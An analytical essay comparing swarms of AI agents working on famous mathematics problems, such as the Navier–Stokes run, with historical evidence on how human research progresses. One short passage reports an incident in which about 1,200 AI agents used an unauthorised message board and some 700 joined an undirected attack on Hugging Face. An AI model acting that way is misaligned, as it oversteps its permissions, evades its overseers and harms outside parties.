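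The run solved none of the other five open Millennium problems. OpenAI took agents away from them, so this is weak evidence of what a full effort would have achieved. The one success came from trying several problems at once, and OpenAI chose where to concentrate after seeing early results. If the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, a much smaller team solved a problem that the swarm did not. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that Alpöge worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

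The 88 hours also followed a long human effort. Quanta Magazine traces it back to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blowup for the Euler equations inside a cylinder. The cylinder's wall may have caused that blowup, and the Millennium problem has no walls. In his 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that didn't need the computer calculations most others relied on. By 2023 he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had used it to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations with an irregular outside force.

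Their method builds a solution in infinitely many layers. As Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon, each new layer is a small, localised correction that varies much faster than the solution so far. The slower parts amplify the correction exponentially until it takes over, just in time for the next layer. The corrections barely affect the slower parts, which makes the process easier to control. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces for all the layers can add up to a rough one. The Millennium problem requires a smooth force, so the remaining step was to make the total smooth. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next to be solved.

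Buckmaster, at New York University, and Alpöge took that step for the Euler equations before OpenAI's run began. They had worked together for about a year, using several language models, and progress was slow until mid-August. Their result was for a fluid with a smooth force, and Lean had verified it by 22 August. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026) gives an example of this kind of work on the related equations for flow through porous material. Claude identified the key elements of the older proof and reproduced it. The mathematicians supplied ideas for adapting it to smooth forces, and the models did much of the bookkeeping and the Lean translation. Working sequentially, a very small group reached almost the same result as the swarm.

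On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and posted a proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes without any force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this stronger than OpenAI's result. If the proof holds, at least one of statements A and B is false, and the agents OpenAI had set to prove it could not have succeeded, however many there were. The two mathematicians had eleven more weeks than the swarm and could study OpenAI's published construction, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods either.

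The three parties still dispute who deserves credit for the September results. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from his work, and whether his private Codex material had played a part. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. If any of their ideas reached the agents, the run started closer to the goal than OpenAI knew, and the 88 hours account for an even smaller part of the whole effort.

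### What people have checked

OpenAI's Lean files cover a forced breakdown in infinite space and in the repeating setting, according to *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026). These are the settings of statements C and D. Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in late September that independent review was incomplete and still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim. The first two papers by other researchers on the construction took it as given without checking it. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR in September believed the 166-page proof was technically correct.

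The most detailed check so far, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), compares the Lean code with the written paper and finds that the two proofs differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5. The paper's argument sums a series whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, while the terms in the Lean proof's series shrink like the inverse fourth power. The two proofs also use different formulas for a bound on the pressure and different arguments for it.

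Their paper gives a simple example. They gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a translation into Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, so the Lean check showed that the theorem was true but not that the original argument was sound. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. In November, Liu still listed a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but the mismatches described here are in steps of the argument, which is a less serious problem.

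The Lean proof matters most for deciding whether a swarm can find a true theorem, but the written proof matters more to anyone who hopes to learn from it. James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from the proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the paper needed serious rewriting before it could help the field. Years of human work on a problem usually produce understanding along the way, and the 88 hours have so far produced much less.

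The proof without a force is at an earlier stage. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but part of it depends on a numerical certificate that hadn't been released in late November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. By then, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement matches the actual problem. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the November results by how far mathematicians have digested them. He ranks Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu's human-readable proof of the unforced Euler blowup first.

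### Smaller groups

Much smaller groups of agents have also solved well-known problems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s and concerns networks that stay in one piece if any one connection is removed. The conjecture is that in every such network, one can choose loops so that each connection lies on exactly two of them. The proof shows that eight loops are enough.

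According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI prompted the model to delegate work to as many as 64 parallel agents, which could communicate with one another. OpenAI also told the model not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Sixty-four agents working for eight hours make 512 agent-hours, about 1/1,700 of the total for 10,000 agents working for 88 hours.

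The proof was surprisingly short and mostly combined methods that people had already tried. A single attempt might find a proof that short, so the 64 agents may have mattered less than the instruction to keep going. Andrew Sutherland thought most of the prompt served to make the model put in the effort. His view fits what Moalla and colleagues found about the effect of detailed prompts on Erdős problems.

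Gusev and Bernal Neira describe another run of about this size. In August, an Anthropic employee without mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left all the mathematics to the model. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 agents. It failed to prove the hypothesis but proved that more than 66% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie where all of them would lie if the hypothesis were true. The previous record, from 2020, was about 42%. Mathematicians then condensed the argument and had reviewers target specific gaps, and a different proof later gave the same bounds.

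| Run | Agents | Reported scale | How findings travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danus, matroid problem | 7 workers | About 5 days, 3,157 facts | Shared graph of reviewed facts |
| Claude, zeros of the zeta function | About 60 | 31 million tokens | One model coordinated the others |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cycle double cover | Up to 64 | At least 8 hours requested | Communication among the agents |
| OpenAI, Euler | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Messages within the group |
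| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours, 130 billion tokens | Messages within groups, merged prompts between them |

The runs used different models on different problems, so we can't tell from the table what a larger group adds. The Navier–Stokes token budget would cover about 4,200 runs the size of Claude's. Nobody has tested whether thousands of separate teams of 60 would do better than one group of 10,000. The closest controlled evidence is from AlphaProof Nexus, where a shared pool helped on only two of six Erdős problems.

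Large groups of agents can at least organise themselves. Gusev and Bernal Neira point to the security incident of July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face that no person directed.

Larger groups also produce more for people to check. Gusev and Bernal Neira assigned swarms of ordinary coding agents whole topics in optimisation and physical science, without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written more than the two researchers thought they could review in several months. The part they had checked contained no major scientific error. A single conjecture leaves less to check, because people need to check only the final proof, however many failed ideas came before it.

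### Shared stores of facts

Danus shares findings through a graph, which is more orderly than a stream of messages. An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long problem no agent can hold everything the group has found. With the graph, each worker can take only the facts it needs. Liu expects designs like this to remain useful as models improve, since any task longer than a model's context needs some such system.

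In Liu's comparisons, the groups did better than a single model. GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, didn't solve the matroid problem that Danus solved with GPT-5.5. Pharos, a successor to Danus for stronger models, found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in algebraic geometry, in 20 hours with no human help. The model it used, GPT-6 Astra, had failed to do this without Pharos, even with an expert's guidance. But Liu helped to build some of these systems and chose the cases, and the single models ran in their ordinary web interface, presumably with far less computing than a five-day run. The comparisons therefore don't show how much of the groups' advantage came from sharing and how much from the extra work.

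A shared store also spreads mistakes, because every worker who uses a false fact inherits the error, whereas an error in one independent attempt doesn't affect the others. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Danus accepts facts after review by a language model, with no formal proof. The final theorem in the matroid run needed 499 facts. If each accepted fact had independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 499 were correct would have been about 61%. With a 1% chance of error per fact, it would have been below 1%.

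Turing Agent, a system built by Chen and colleagues, uses Lean for these checks. It translates written proofs into Lean, starting by breaking a theorem into smaller claims. Before any agent works on the claims, Lean must confirm that together they imply the theorem. Once Lean confirms this, several agents can prove different claims at the same time, and the system records lessons from failed attempts for later use. Lean's first check doesn't establish that the claims are true or easier to prove than the theorem.

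Chen and colleagues tried the system on theoretical computer science results from OpenAI's October release. It completed Lean proofs for three results that OpenAI had not fully verified, and one of the proofs used about a hundred verified auxiliary claims. Some of the claims the agents proved were not used in the final proofs, and the same was true of most of the facts in the Danus run. The agents had a written argument to follow, though they had to fill in missing steps. An open problem has no such argument, and finding a good way to divide the problem may be the hardest part.

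## What the record of human research shows

People also have to choose between trying many directions and staying with one, and records of their work go back much further than records of AI work. If discovery is mostly repeated sampling, a scientist's best paper should be as likely to be one of their first as one of their last, and a century-old conjecture should be no closer to a proof than a new one. If discovery depends mostly on accumulated work, strong papers should follow long preparation, and old problems should get easier as related results build up.

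### Where a scientist's best paper falls

The best-known evidence for sampling comes from physics. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, reconstructed the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published over at least 20 years. They counted each paper's citations in its first ten years and noted where each physicist's most cited paper came in the sequence. It was about equally likely to be the first, the last or any paper in between. Shuffling the papers in each career at random gave the same pattern.

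Physicists tend to publish their most cited paper in the first two decades of their careers because they publish most of their papers then. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, a paper's citations are the product of two numbers. One, called Q, is specific to the scientist and hardly changes over a career. The other is luck, drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that is the same for every scientist.

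This model is best-of-n with papers as attempts, and in it a higher Q can replace many papers. If the luck factor is log-normal and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the luckiest of ten papers typically gets about 4.5 times the citations of an ordinary one, the luckiest of 100 about 12 times, and the luckiest of 1,000 about 24 times. In that case, a physicist whose Q is 2.6 times a colleague's can expect as big a success from ten papers as the colleague can from 100.

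But each paper builds on the work of a whole field, and a physicist's 48th paper may depend on the previous 47, so a paper isn't a fresh attempt. The shuffling test shows that a physicist's papers don't become systematically more cited over a career, which could also happen if people take on harder problems as they learn more.

Citations also measure how much other people use a paper, not how long a chain of results it needed. *The top 100 papers* (Van Noorden, Maher and Nuzzo, 2014) reports that the most cited paper describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a solution. A proof that finishes a line of research may get few citations because it leaves little to do. Sinatra and colleagues found that Q picked out Nobel laureates better than simple citation counts did, but a prize is weak evidence of depth too. Nobel committees reward influence and can name at most three people, however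 many others the discovery depended on.

### How long conjectures stay open

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied how long conjectures take to be proved, using both proved and open ones. They could not reject the simplest model, in which each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being proved each year, whatever its age. Under this model, the average wait would be 100 years, and half of all conjectures would be proved within 69 years.

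This is the pass@k formula with years in place of attempts. Taken literally, it means that 99 years of failed work on a conjecture bring its proof no closer. Suppose instead that progress accumulates, and a proof needs five discoveries in a fixed order, each taking 20 years on average. The average wait would still be 100 years, but mathematicians would prove only 0.4% of conjectures in the first 20 years, compared with 18% if the yearly chance were a constant 1%. For a conjecture still unproved after a century, the yearly chance would be about 2% and rising.

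The available data can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Hisano and Sornette think there are too few conjectures for a meaningful conclusion, and that the growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true distribution. If each mathematician had contributed equally, the yearly chance of a proof should have risen as their numbers grew. A constant 1% would mean that each additional mathematician added less than the one before.

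Differences between conjectures also make the record harder to interpret. Pak (2020), in *What if they are all wrong?*, compares some conjectures to a 100-metre dash and others to an ironman triathlon. In a mixed group, people prove the easy ones first, so the average yearly chance of a proof falls with age, as it did with the benchmark problems that remained after many attempts. Accumulated work pushes that chance up. The two effects could roughly cancel, making the yearly chance look constant.

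*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The first four took 8, 24, 60 and 78 years. The list leaves out conjectures that are still open, so it makes waits look shorter than they are. The 24-year wait was for the Weil conjectures, which André Weil stated in 1949 and which concern the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. Pierre Deligne proved the last of them in 1973 with a theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had built largely for this purpose, so in this case the wait was time spent building up the knowledge the proof needed.

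A problem can stay open for decades without being deep. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years, in just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Thomas Bloom said someone could have found the proof in the 1980s, and he traces its core ideas to a 1983 paper. He suspects people tried the natural version of the key step, saw it fail and gave up, when a small variation would have worked. He also thinks only a small proportion of open problems are like this, and that nobody knows in advance which ones.

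### Runs of strong work

A scientist's two best papers tend to come close together, though the best may come at a random point in the career. In *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Lu Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists, measuring success by auction prices, audience ratings and citations after ten years, respectively. In all three groups, a person's most successful works came close together much more often than in randomly shuffled careers.

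Their explanation is a "hot streak", a period in which a person's work is consistently better than usual. About 90% of the scientists had at least one, and most had only one. Streaks lasted 3.7 years on average, and the scientists didn't publish more during them. A streak can start at any point in a career, so the position of the best paper still looks random, consistent with the result of Sinatra and colleagues. But hot streaks contradict the assumption that every paper is a separate draw.

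In a second study, *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), Lu Liu and colleagues looked at what people did before a streak. They used neural networks to classify the styles of paintings and films, and sorted scientists' papers into topics by shared references. People worked on an unusually wide range of styles or topics before a streak, then concentrated on a few once it began. Streaks were associated with exploration followed by concentration, but not with either one alone.

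This pattern resembles the best plan for a problem with many dead ends. But the study is observational, and the cause could run the other way, since a scientist may concentrate on a topic after a success there brings grants and students. Citations make this harder to settle, because papers on one topic often cite each other, and a well-known paper draws attention to related ones. Three related papers on a fashionable subject can look like a streak even if none of them depends on the others' results.

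### Funding that allows for failure

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, come closer to testing cause and effect. They compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects for shorter periods and expects results before it renews a grant.

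The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. It gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and it measured each person's output before and after the appointment date. It estimated that HHMI funding raised the number of papers by 39% and the number of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%. The HHMI scientists also wrote more papers that did worse than anything they had published before, and the keywords of their papers changed more.

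The larger number of failures suggests these scientists made riskier attempts, and the long horizon gave them time to try again. This supports trying different things within one career as much as staying on one problem. HHMI let people abandon a project, so the study doesn't show that five years on one problem beat five one-year projects. HHMI scientists also received more money and prestige, which can both raise citations, and HHMI may have chosen people with promise that their records didn't yet show.

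### What twice as many researchers produce

Economists who study growth have tried to measure how much extra researchers add. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones wrote the yearly output of new ideas as

new ideas = δ · L^λ · A^φ,

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the duplication exponent. If it is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the output. If it is below 1, some of them repeat each other's work, and doubling gives less. The other exponent, φ, says how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help, and negative if people have already found the easy ideas and each new one takes more work.

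The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s, but productivity growth hadn't risen. Jones therefore doubted that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. The table shows how much output grows for different values of λ if the stock of ideas stays fixed.

| λ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | 10,000 times |
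|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 6 |

Estimates of λ vary a lot. Kortum (1993), in *Equilibrium R&D and the Patent–R&D Ratio*, gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.6 for how strongly patents respond to research effort. Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled published estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found an average of about 0.2. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues assumed λ rather than estimating it, using 1 for their main results and 0.75 as a check.

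Repeated sampling alone can produce an exponent below 1. If 100 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of solving the same problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. With 200 researchers it is 87%, or 1.4 times as much, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. If the extra hundred worked on a different problem of the same difficulty, the expected number of solutions would double. So λ partly measures how well researchers avoid duplicating each other's work. It also reflects other effects, for example if the extra researchers are less able or if firms patent weaker ideas as they hire more people.

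These numbers are weak evidence about 10,000 agents working on one conjecture, because they come from firms and countries working on thousands of problems at once, and from much smaller changes in the number of researchers. Still, the agents are copies of the same model, so without coordination they might duplicate each other's work more than people with different training do.

The same literature is also discouraging about how much accumulated knowledge speeds up research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the United States has halved about every 13 years, so maintaining the same growth now takes many more researchers. Earlier ideas clearly help with later ones, but on balance new ideas have become harder to find.

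### Seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed it around 1637. In 1908 the University of Göttingen began administering a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof, and Simon Singh's book *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997) reports that 621 attempts arrived in the first year, all of them wrong. Most came from amateurs, so they are weak evidence of what 621 good mathematicians could have done, but checking them took up a lot of the department's time.

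Andrew Wiles had dreamed of proving Fermat's Last Theorem since childhood, but he began working on it seriously in 1986, after Ken Ribet linked it to a conjecture of Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura. They had conjectured that every elliptic curve, a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation, corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. Gerhard Frey had suggested that a solution to Fermat's equation would give an elliptic curve that violated this conjecture. Jean-Pierre Serre made the idea precise, and Ribet proved the missing link. Anyone who could prove the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture for a large enough class of curves would now prove Fermat's theorem as well. Wiles worked on it at Princeton for seven years and told almost nobody.

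| Part of the argument | Who supplied it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture linking elliptic curves to modular forms | Taniyama, Shimura | 1950s |
| The first case, from which the argument starts | Robert Langlands, Jerrold Tunnell | Around 1980 |
| Proof that the conjecture implies Fermat's theorem | Frey, Serre, Ribet | Mid-1980s |
| Theory of how the relevant structures can vary | Barry Mazur | Late 1980s |
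| Method for bounding a key quantity, which Wiles later had to replace | Victor Kolyvagin, Matthias Flach | Around 1990 |
| Extension from the first case to the whole class of curves | Wiles, with Richard Taylor for the last step | 1986–1994 |

Other people developed some of these tools while Wiles was already at work. If ten thousand attempts had started in 1980, each would have had to prove Ribet's theorem and develop Mazur's theory itself, which is much harder than finding the proof in 1993.

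Wiles announced his proof in June 1993. A referee's questions exposed a gap in the part that used the method of Kolyvagin and Flach. Wiles and his former student Taylor tried for months to repair it. In September 1994, while trying to understand exactly why the method failed, Wiles saw that the reason for the failure was what he needed to rescue an approach he had given up about three years earlier. His paper, *Modular Elliptic Curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, appeared in 1995 with a companion paper by Taylor and Wiles.

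The final step depended on two failures Wiles remembered in detail. A fresh attempt based only on the published literature would have had neither. A record of failed approaches, like the one Rethlas keeps, could preserve this kind of information, but Wiles also had to see that the two failures fitted together.

Wiles is a selected case, because historians write much more about the mathematician who succeeded after seven years than about those who spent seven years on a conjecture and got nothing. His secrecy also had a drawback, since the gap in his proof came to light only when other experts read the whole argument. Wiles was over 40 when he finished, so he could not receive a Fields Medal, and the International Mathematical Union gave him a special silver plaque instead. The age limit favours work that a person can complete by 40, which makes the medal an awkward measure of how long a discovery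 took.

### Problems that split

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone with anything to say about a problem to contribute on his blog, an effort he called the Polymath Project. In *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Hartnett quotes Terence Tao as saying that a suitable problem should generate "a number of simpler sub-problems" that people can largely work on in parallel.

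The first project concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, on a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions, any set that contains a fixed share of the cells must include a complete line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 by indirect methods, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof. Dozens of mathematicians wrote thousands of comments, and after a few months they found such a proof, which also gave more exact information. Participants already knew the theorem was true, so they avoided one of the main risks of working on an open problem.

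A later group project, led by Tao, improved a result about prime numbers very quickly once the ideas were available, but each new idea came from an individual. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone and was almost unknown, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Nobody had proved this for any fixed distance before. Zhang hadn't tried to make the number small, and his argument had several parts that people could improve separately. Within a few months the group had reduced 70 million to 4,680. James Maynard, working on his own, then reached 600 with a different method, a version of which Tao found independently. The group adopted Maynard's ideas and got down to 246.

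Polymath ran 15 more projects in the decade after the first, but it didn't become a normal way to do mathematics. Hartnett attributes this to the work of checking contributions. More contributors made a mistake more likely, and a moderator had to read everything. Lean removes this bottleneck by checking proofs automatically. In November 2023 Tao, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which is about sets of numbers whose sums overlap a lot. Tao then split the proof into lemmas of about five lines, which volunteers claimed and wrote in Lean. They finished one extra task 46 minutes after he posted it.

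The proof itself had a different history. Gowers, Green and Tao made progress on the conjecture in the early 2000s and then got stuck. They proved it with Manners about two decades later, when techniques he had developed from probability theory turned out to fit with Gowers's earlier ideas. Four people did that part, and it's not obvious how 40 could have done it faster. People could divide the work only after somebody knew the whole argument.

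Some open problems are already divided into many smaller questions. Tao's next project set out to determine, for every ordered pair of different laws from a list of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, whether the first implies the second, which makes 22 million questions. Proving one implication doesn't usually require the others, though known answers settle many further cases by simple logic. Tao's condition holds almost perfectly here, and adding people or machines helps until only the hard cases remain. Most famous conjectures can't be split like this, or at least nobody has found a way to do it.

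### Twenty-four years on one conjecture

After OpenAI published its October manuscripts, the Czech news site Root.cz reported on a mathematician it calls Jake Boggan, who had spent 24 years trying to prove what the site calls "Bernett's conjecture". OpenAI's model had allegedly found a proof. Root.cz doesn't state the conjecture, but the name may be a misspelling of Barnette's conjecture, a question from 1969 about whether certain networks contain a route that visits every point exactly once. The site also noted that the manuscripts hadn't been peer reviewed.

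A better-documented case is Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, quotes her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, as saying that she has worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he has known her. The 2002 conjecture is about puzzles in which the value of one variable fixes the value of any variable linked to it. Roughly, the conjecture is that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can tell puzzles in which almost all the links can be satisfied from those in which almost none can. OpenAI's October results included a proof.

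Comparing 24 years with the average of three hours that the model spent on each published result can mislead, because mathematicians who work on a conjecture for decades also teach, write other papers and publish partial results that the model could read. In 2018, for example, Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker version of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the new proof builds on work like theirs, the three hours were the last part of a much longer effort. The case would be much stronger evidence that a short attempt can replace years of work if the proof used none of it.

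The comparison also selects for cases like these. People had probably spent years on many of the problems that OpenAI gave its model, so any system that solved a few hundred would have solved someone's life's work. The public would hear about that person, not about the mathematicians whose problems the model failed to solve.

Gowers had a similar experience on a smaller scale. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he said that GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He chose these problems before he knew whether the model could solve them, so they are less subject to selection than the problems on OpenAI's list. A model can therefore have a high chance per attempt of solving a problem that takes an expert considerable time. The time people have spent on a problem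 is a poor guide to how many attempts a model needs.
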